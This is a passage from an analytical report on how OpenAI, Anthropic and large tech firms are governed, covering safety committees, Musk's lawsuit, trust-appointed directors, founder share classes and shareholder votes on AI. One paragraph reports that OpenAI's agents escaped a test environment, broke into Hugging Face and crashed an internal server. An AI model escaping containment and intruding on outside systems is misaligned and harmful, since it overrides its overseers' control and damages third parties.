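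The committee's chairman is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive. He testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and had delayed other releases by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter reported no resistance from the company.

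This sworn testimony about actual releases is better evidence of working power than most ethics boards can offer. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two delays of a few days would show much less power than two that made the company miss a product launch. In 2026 OpenAI also paused some training and shelved a planned release, but a pause that managers choose does not show that the committee could have forced one.

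The Hugging Face incident raises doubts about whether information reaches the committee in time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

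The committee's members are part-time directors. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, there was no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive and had announced its first full-time hires only in March. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description fits the budgets and staffing, but it fits less well with an agreement that lets the Foundation's committee stop releases.

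The overlap between the two boards is a further problem. In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If the PBC's nine directors unanimously approved a plan and the Foundation's full board needed six votes to oppose it, at least five people would have to vote against what they had just supported. The committee avoids part of this difficulty because it can act without the full board, but that board chooses its members.

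### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a business for their own gain. Donors cannot normally enforce a charity's purpose, so Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's leaders had breached. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited at the charity's expense, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

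After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop if they found the claims out of time, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors therefore did not decide either the accusation against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings.

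OpenAI had argued for time limits of three years on the trust claim and two years on the unjust enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal. Counted back from August 2024, those limits fall in August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first investment in 2019, before both dates. Musk insisted that the leaders had clearly enriched themselves and that the only question was when.

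Musk said he would appeal. Other claims in the case were still pending, so he first asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the ones he had lost. When Mondaq described the case some months after the verdict, she had not ruled on this request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims mostly concern competition between OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

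The verdict suggests that a private lawsuit is a poor way to supervise a charity that changes gradually, though it is little guide to whether a charity may convert its business in this way. A donor may have little harm to point to at the first change, and may miss the filing deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious. The attorneys general could act before the conversion, and the California agreement expressly reserves the state's rights.

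### Did the public gain or lose from the conversion?

OpenAI's leaders mainly argued that they needed far more capital than they had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. They also said that profit caps made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many competitors. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that it was complying with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed on a fair account of the facts. The new structure would also make the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world.

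Whether the nonprofit's new stake is worth more than its old rights depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. OpenAI has not published its recent profit caps, so this example assumes that investors put in $100 billion and could receive up to ten times that amount. Under the caps, investors would get the first $1 trillion of profit and the nonprofit would get the rest. If total profits were $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $200 billion under the caps and $312 billion from a 26% stake. If profits were $5 trillion, it would receive $4 trillion under the caps but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The two amounts are equal when profits are about $1.35 trillion. The example leaves out the nonprofit's small original stake and the new warrant, but it shows that the nonprofit gave up the most in the case of extremely large profits, which its founders had created the caps to handle.

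Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth and so might make it less willing to delay a model. So far the Foundation has spent slowly. In March 2026 it planned to give away at least $1 billion over the next year, roughly 0.5% of a stake worth about $190 billion. The law would require a private foundation to distribute about 5%.

The campaign's central objection concerns directors' legal duty. In its May 2025 letter, the campaign argued that the power to elect directors is much weaker than the power to manage a company. A PBC director appointed by the nonprofit has the same duty to balance profit and purpose as one appointed by investors. If the nonprofit replaced a director for favouring profit, the successor might feel bound to make the same choice. Goldblatt argues more generally that the PBC form works badly for a mission-driven entity.

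The campaign probably overstates this point, since Delaware's lenient balancing test would usually let the successor choose caution. But that leniency also supports a version of Goldblatt's argument, because a corporate form that allows almost any balance cannot hold a company to its mission once directors who are less committed to it take over.

The final agreement met part of the objection with a rule that puts the mission first on safety and security. The November 2025 statement called the agreement a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. It said the rule regrettably does not clearly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the rule extends. The rule surely covers a decision to release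 a dangerous model, but it might not cover a decision to cut the research budget for safer models.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That is too strong, because the nonprofit did dismiss its chief executive, even if it could not make the decision last, and Kolter's later testimony describes two formal delays. A fairer criticism is that the public has never seen the nonprofit win a serious dispute with the company's management.

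Specialists in charity law apply a different standard. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, who complained in 2024 that the press had missed the story of the nonprofit, treat OpenAI's board as the board of a charity. By that standard, the directors of 2023 were entitled to disregard investors' losses, and their decisions should be judged by whether they served the mission. Reinstating Altman then needs as much justification as dismissing him. The best justification is probably that, if most employees had moved to Microsoft, the charity would have controlled a company with almost no staff while an ordinary corporation continued the work. In the conversion, too, the directors had to serve the mission. A charity's directors may sell or exchange a power, but only for something that serves the mission at least as well, and money is a doubtful substitute for control over AGI if AGI is as dangerous as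 OpenAI's founders feared.

The attorneys general were the only outsiders who could demand better terms, and they won significant concessions. Much now depends on whether they enforce them. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of the commitments, but potentially noncompliant on the mission-only rule, the independence of directors and the resources it gives the Foundation. The campaign opposed the conversion, so its findings of potential noncompliance deserve some caution. It was easy to verify, however, that with under two months left before the deadline, OpenAI had not named a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Both directors who joined in July served on both boards, and they also run companies that are customers of OpenAI.

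### The planned listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator but had not decided when to list, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. In early December, NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish news report, said OpenAI planned to list in 2027 but had not set a date. The report, which draws on American press accounts, says OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target. Brockman told staff that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business figures, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

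That instruction does not breach the agreements with the attorneys general, because the mission-only rule covers only safety and security. But it may affect safety indirectly if staff drop slower research or feel pressure to finish tests sooner. The committee would see the finished model but might not know what work staff had skipped for lack of time.

Selling new shares also dilutes the Foundation's stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% if the company issued new shares for all of that money. A smaller stake makes it easier for other shareholders to remove directors, which takes two-thirds of all votes. Assuming that every share votes, removal required about 90% of the other shareholders' votes when the Foundation held 26%. It would require about 86% at 22.3%,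 and about 81% if a listing reduced the stake to 18%.

The Foundation would still have a strong defence. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove only three directors in a year, and the Foundation alone would choose their replacements. Its power to appoint directors depends on its Class N shares, so ordinary dilution of its financial stake would not remove that power. However, the Foundation's board could give up those shares, and nearly all of its members are also directors of the company, which is preparing to list.

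## What does Anthropic show about a trust that elects directors?

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, set up a for-profit company, raised money from ordinary investors, and in 2023 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the right to choose some of the directors. This was roughly the reverse of what OpenAI's founders did, who started with a charity and brought in investors later. Choosing directors is the trust's main power. It has never had the power to run Anthropic the way OpenAI's nonprofit once ran its subsidiary.

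### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic was already a PBC, but its shareholders elected the directors and could replace any who gave the public interest more weight than the shareholders wanted. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which describes the legal design, presents the trust as the company's main addition to the PBC form.

The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic planned for five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic picked the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

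A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duty. The trust agreement therefore allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. This is awkward because the trust exists partly to resist stockholders. The trustees' duty is also less focused on the mission than that of the directors of OpenAI's charity. They must use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with its mission, and a trustee who ruined the business for a small gain in safety would probably breach that duty.

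The trust gained the right to elect directors gradually, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and it was to elect a majority of the board within four years at the latest. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could elect one of five directors in December 2023 and would eventually elect three.

The 2023 design also had what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience and because the stakes would be higher.

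Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be, and the size mattered a lot. If the founders held 20% of the votes, for example, the other stockholders could have abolished the trust by themselves at a threshold of 75%, but would have needed some of the founders' votes at 85%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, focused on this omission in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, arguing that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. He was right about the lack of evidence, but the undisclosed threshold could just as easily have been high as low.

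### How the trust filled its seats

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. TheWrap noted that at least two of them, like some of the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Altman, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

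Most of that group has since left. Shah now chairs the trust, and the newer trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he attends meetings of OpenAI's commercial board without a vote. The Foundation therefore now has two directors who are not on the company's board.

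The trust appointed directors slowly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that it chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed. Parallax's *The Trust*, a post on an anonymous blog, dates the trust's majority on the board to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. This was within the four-year limit and seven weeks after Anthropic loosened its scaling policy, its set of rules for developing dangerous models. Before that appointment, directors chosen by the trust could not have outvoted the rest of the board, so Anthropic's earlier conduct is little evidence of how well a trust-appointed majority works.

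### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
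| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |

General matters are those on which shareholders vote together, such as shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. The board has seven members, and the founders' votes decide the three seats outside Class T. In 2023 Anthropic reserved a seat for its newer investors to fill. After the listing, investors apparently cannot fill any seat over the founders' objections.

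Class F is a single share whose vote count adjusts to the number of other votes. If the other shares have 1 billion votes, the Class F share has about 1.004 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 500 million Class A shares, the Class F share has about 1.506 billion. Selling more stock therefore never reduces the founders' 50.1% of the vote, as it would if they held ordinary shares.

Public investors bought very little influence. Before the listing, DT Next's *Corporate experiment* put the planned sale at roughly $65 billion of shares, or about 6% of the company according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. If every share outside Class F had a vote, the new investors would have 6% of the remaining 49.9% of votes, or about 3% of the total. Their actual share is a little higher because Class N shares do not normally vote.

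The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Both come from outside the company, which is a good start, but if they disagree, the committee has no majority and the full board would have to settle the matter. California's agreement with OpenAI expressly allows that company's safety committee to halt a release. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who proposed a federal charter for AI developers, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

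### How few people direct 50.1% of the votes?

Founder LLC's seven members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; Christopher Olah; Jared Kaplan; Tom Brown; Sam McCandlish; and Jack Clark. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore control more than half of the votes on general matters. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

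Dario Amodei cannot direct the share alone. Even with his sister's support, he would need two more founders. This spreads power more widely than if one founder held most of the votes, but all seven founders have worked together for years and may not disagree often.

If some founders leave, those who stay need fewer allies.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed to direct the Class F share |
|---|---|
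| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

Two people could eventually direct 50.1% of the votes. Class F begins to expire only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition follows, so Class F could last about eighteen months after the group falls below three. A supermajority of the founders can end it sooner.

Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, reports that the founders' agreement also covers deadlock. If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F share generally follows the Class A shareholders. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% in favour, the Class F votes split in the same proportions and the proposal passes. This gives ordinary investors real influence when the founders are evenly divided. Deadlock is more likely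 on the decisions inside Founder LLC that need more than a simple majority.

### Could the trust replace the chief executive?

The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove him, the president or any other employee, and NDTV Profit reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. But the board can dismiss him, and the trust elects most of the board. If the trustees wanted him replaced, they could ask the directors they had elected to do it, remove any who refused, and appoint others who might agree.

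If all seven directors attend, a dismissal needs four votes. The trust could supply them if it chose the directors for all four Class T seats, but the registration statement says only that it "generally" has the authority to elect and remove those directors, and there seems to be a significant exception. Mowshowitz describes one of the four seats as "trickier". Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told DT Next that a board committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of the trust's four appointments.

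The committee is probably the nominating committee. If the trust needs its consent to fill the fourth seat, the trustees can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors, which is not a majority. Under Delaware's default rule, three directors would also be too few to hold a valid meeting. They would need the support of whoever held the fourth seat or of one of the three directors elected with the founders' votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both on the board, so the fourth vote would most likely come from the current holder of the fourth seat, whom the committee has presumably already accepted.

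The trust therefore probably can't replace the chief executive by itself, but it could with one ally on the board. That is still a serious power, though a weaker one than a majority of seats suggests.

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects a majority of its directors. Controlled companies don't need a nominating committee made up of independent directors, and The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If this is the committee Fried meant, the trust's power over the board has, oddly, allowed a founder to join the body that can resist one of the trust's appointments.

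Even directors whom the trust chose freely would not have to follow its instructions. Each director has a duty to Anthropic, which includes balancing profit with the public interest, and might conclude that dismissing the chief executive would harm both. The trustees can remove a director who disappoints them, but they cannot vote in the director's place.

In the earlier power-grid example, the trustees could not order the $2 billion delay. Anthropic's policy is to tell the trust before deploying a model, so the trustees should at least know about the release beforehand. They could then urge the directors to delay it, and the directors would know that the trust might remove them. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to find replacements willing to join the board and vote on a technical question at short notice, and the model might be on sale by then. The power to choose directors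 is much better suited to changing a company's habits over several years than to stopping an imminent release.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that the founders, voting with the employees, can overrule the trust. His claim is plausible, given how Anthropic has divided the votes. Class E gives employees a vote on certain special matters, and by his account it distributes those votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. Class E expires when Class F does. An obvious use for such a class is to have staff approve changes that the founders should not make alone, especially changes to the trust.

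The supermajority clause from 2023 therefore seems to survive in a different form. According to The Business Times, once the founders' share is gone, shareholders would need 85% of all Class A shares to take back the trust's seats. That is very hard to reach in a large listed company, where many shareholders never vote. If the holders of 10% of the shares didn't vote, more than 94% of the remaining shares would have to support the change. While the founders' share exists, an agreement between the founders and the employees looks like the easier way to take back the seats.

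In 2023, the people who could undo the trust were stockholders, most of whom had invested for profit. After the listing, the trust looks well protected against outside investors but much less protected against the founders and their staff. That may suit someone who mainly worries about pressure from investors, but it is less reassuring to anyone who worries that the founders might become reckless.

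OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return without a formal vote. Anthropic's staff could likewise threaten to leave if the directors elected by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei. On Mowshowitz's reading, the staff could also vote with the founders to overrule the trustees.

Anthropic's employees might use that power differently, though. Those with the most Class E votes have promised the most shares to charity, so they personally gain less from a higher share price than OpenAI's staff stood to gain from the sale pending in 2023. They may have joined because they care about safety, and some have called for the company to slow its training of new models. But they also chose to work for these founders, and many would probably trust the founders over five trustees they had never met.

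Fried described the trust's authority as "watered down" but told DT Next that the changes made for the listing don't "fundamentally change the governance of the company". He is skeptical of strong trusts. He and Reiter argue that mission guardians can damage both investors and the mission, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. His judgement is reasonable if the trust was never likely to confront the founders. But if the trust was valuable mainly because it could confront them, losing free choice of the fourth director is a large change, because that seat gave it a majority.

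### After the founders

When Class F ends, the trust keeps its right to elect directors and Class A shareholders elect the others. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. This is a slight exaggeration, because the trustees do not set strategy or manage the company. But they would face no other large block of votes, so the trustees serving then will matter more than the current ones.

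The board would also become staggered at that point. Directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. Companies once widely used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer had to win several annual elections to gain control. Most large American companies have since dropped them under pressure from shareholders. At Anthropic, outside investors could not win a majority of the board while the trust keeps its four seats, and staggering would also slow their efforts to replace the other three directors.

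Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the company's rules would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions. But as with any PBC, those provisions give directors a lot of discretion, so the mission would stay in the charter but the new directors might give it little weight.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' doubts

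Anthropic told prospective investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the company warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which gives them less personal reason to put profit first.

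The company has a practical case for the founders' votes. Without them, a hostile investor could buy enough Class A shares to elect three directors and then try to win over a fourth. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, adds that the structure makes unwanted mergers and takeovers more difficult. Anthropic has long worried about authoritarians gaining control of its technology, and a change of ownership is one way they could. This argument supports giving the founders a strong defence against buyers, but it does less to explain why they should also influence one of the trust's own appointments.

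Investors' advocates dislike the structure out of concern for accountability to shareholders. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, values Anthropic at nearly $1.48 trillion but called the design "deviously self-serving" and wants a much larger discount on the shares to compensate. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long objected to founders having more votes than their financial stake would give them. Someone could agree with both complaints and still support the structure because they think shareholders would press Anthropic to take more risks.

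Critics who care mainly about safety have changed their target. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investor influence. The listing has largely resolved the last problem, since investors cannot outvote the founders or easily remove the trust. It has also reduced the opacity, because a listed company has to publish its charter. The criticism that the trust and the board are weak is still persuasive, but Founder LLC is now the body most able to exploit that weakness.

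Others doubt whether the trustees have the right expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The recent appointments support him. Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke have run large institutions and understand public policy, but none of them is known, as Christiano was, for technical work on AI safety. They may be better than a researcher at choosing directors, which is the trust's main job. But they are probably less able to tell whether the company's staff have underestimated a model's dangers, and would need advice from people who don't report to management.

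Frazier calls Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and describes the selection of five trustees as a gamble on their character. He thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission but also raises questions about independence. Trustees have since chosen new trustees, which has diluted the founders' influence but not removed it, because the first trustees picked the next ones, who will help pick those after them.

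Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability above all, but she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. No such crisis has happened in public. There is also no public record of the trust removing a director or of its directors outvoting the founders' side, so we don't know whether the trustees would be willing to use their power against the founders.

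## What power do shareholders, founders and business partners have?

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have no charity or trust that appoints their directors. Under ordinary company law, their shareholders can vote on directors, put proposals to the annual meeting and sue. At Alphabet and Meta the founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders can win a vote only if the founders let them.

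### Elections and proposals

Shareholders rarely reject a director, partly because there are usually only as many candidates as seats. Low support mostly serves as a warning. Investors also use these elections to protest about other matters. *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), describes one such protest. Amazon left several shareholder proposals off its 2026 ballot, and some investors responded by campaigning against Patricia Stonesifer, a member of the board committee they held responsible.

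A shareholder proposal usually requests a report or a policy change, and the board can ignore it even if it wins a majority. Filing one is inexpensive for shareholders because a federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, makes companies include eligible proposals in their own voting materials. The US securities regulator, the SEC, proposed abolishing the rule in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority. Shareholders would then generally have to send out their own materials to win votes, unless state law or a company's own rules required inclusion, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027.

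Amazon's recent meetings suggest that fewer shareholder proposals may reach a vote when the regulator doesn't review companies' requests to exclude them. In 2025 Amazon asked to exclude twelve proposals. The regulator's staff agreed on only five, and four of the others reached the ballot. In 2026 the staff stopped reviewing such requests, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

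### What investors have asked about AI

The table below lists the main AI proposals with published results. Most of the figures for Microsoft and Amazon come from Microsoft (2025) and two PRI records, *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*. The 2025 percentages for Alphabet are calculated from the vote counts in TechGraph, excluding abstentions.

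The last column estimates the result without insiders' votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from company filings, excludes all of Alphabet's ten-vote shares. *Meta AGM Results*, a corporate governance blog post, excludes only the votes of Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Both assume that insiders voted with the board.

| Company and year | Request | Support | Without insiders |
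|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | 36.2% | Not published |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 13.4% | Not published |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its checks catch customers who use its AI and cloud products to violate human rights | 26.3% | Not published |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | Not published |
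| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on censorship risks in generative AI | 0.7% | Not published |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.8% | Not published |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 18.4% | Not published |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Measures on AI-driven advertising and human rights | 14.3% | Not published |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Measures on discrimination in generative AI | 0.5% | Not published |
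| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

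None of these proposals passed, and support has been falling. Glass Lewis calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Support probably fell partly because the proposals became more numerous and varied, including one at Amazon for a worker-oriented AI council that almost nobody supported. But Microsoft's shareholders voted on nearly the same question about data two years in a row, and support dropped by more than half. Investors seem to have become less willing to press boards on AI. Glass Lewis thinks they hesitate to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible remedy.

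Most of the proposals concern data, privacy, misinformation, human rights or the environment. None addresses who may approve the release of a model that could help criminals attack power grids. The closest is the one about Alphabet's audit committee, filed for a Canadian church pension plan. Alphabet's board replied that it already had enough technical knowledge and had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. That committee met once in 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with getting the company to act before the vote, but offers no evidence that the board created the committee in response.

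Votes may understate investors' influence, because a company can offer a concession in return for the withdrawal of a proposal. One of the regulator's arguments for abolishing Rule 14a-8 is that it gives shareholders more bargaining power. Shareholders can also resubmit a proposal that lost with a large minority of the vote. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, reports that the human rights proposal at Microsoft was on the ballot again for the meeting on 8 December 2026, and that its supporters together owned more than $300 million of the company's shares, up from $80 million a year earlier.

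### How 85% of outside votes lost at Meta

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on whether to ask the company to abandon its dual-class shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's, carry ten. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official count, and the second row subtracts Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes from the votes against.

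| | For | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official result | 1,313 million | 3,648 million | 26.5% |
| Without Zuckerberg's votes | 1,313 million | 229 million | 85.2% |

The second row is an estimate, because Meta does not publish results by share class. It is probably close, since all the other shareholders at the meeting had only about 1,762 million votes between them, too few to account for the 3,648 million cast against the proposal. The proposal would have lost even if all of those shareholders had supported it.

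Zuckerberg's votes also protect directors. John Elkann, who attended fewer than 75% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, won re-election with 82.7% of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes, he would have received 44.6%.

Alphabet has the same arrangement with two founders instead of one. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, so they have a majority only when they vote together. Alphabet pays its employees in a third class of shares that carries no votes, so issuing stock to staff never weakens the founders' control. A proposal for equal voting received 31.1% of the votes in 2026, or an estimated 96% without the ten-vote shares.

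Founders' votes defeated the proposals for equal voting, which nearly all outside investors wanted, but the AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. At Microsoft and Amazon, where no class of shares has extra votes, shareholders also rejected every AI proposal in the table. Giving each Meta share one vote would make it possible to replace Zuckerberg, but it probably wouldn't make the company more cautious about AI unless its investors changed their minds.

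### Suing directors for failing to oversee a risk

Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, as in the earlier cases about Cerence's customer numbers and Cruise's robotaxis. Those suits encourage a company to describe its AI accurately, but not to make it safe. The directors' duty of oversight relates more directly to safety because it concerns what they did about a risk.

Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court set out the test. Shareholders have to prove one of two things:

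- the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and controlling the risk;
- the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring clear warnings.

In both situations, a shareholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were neglecting their duty. A poor system or a bad decision isn't enough. The judge in the original case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win with.

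Procedure makes such a lawsuit even harder for shareholders, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders have to persuade the court that the directors cannot make that decision fairly, usually because most of them could be liable themselves. They have to do so with specific facts, before they can question witnesses or demand most internal documents, and many cases end at this stage.

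Courts do let some shareholder suits over poor oversight proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was the company's most critical risk, yet the board had no committee for it and no regular procedure for discussing it. An AI developer whose board never discussed dangerous models would look similar. But Delaware's judges have mostly applied the duty of oversight to companies that broke the law, and they have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. In many dangerous uses of AI, the user breaks the law but the company that released the model does not.

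Suppose the board in the power-grid example hears the staff's estimate of a 1% chance of an attack, discusses it and releases the model anyway. If an attack follows, an oversight claim would probably fail, because the warning reached the directors and they considered it. The claim would be much stronger if the directors had no way of hearing about such dangers, or had ignored repeated warnings. Even then, shareholders could recover only the company's $30 billion loss, not the public's $400 billion.

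In 2025, pension funds took Meta's directors to trial, accusing them of ignoring a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Meta had paid a $5 billion fine since signing that agreement. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify and before the court could rule. LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a Greek report based on the Financial Times and Associated Press, adds that Meta was reportedly considering moving its incorporation from Delaware to a state friendlier to founders, such as Nevada. A founder with most of the votes can usually get such a move approved, and so has some choice over which state's law applies to him.

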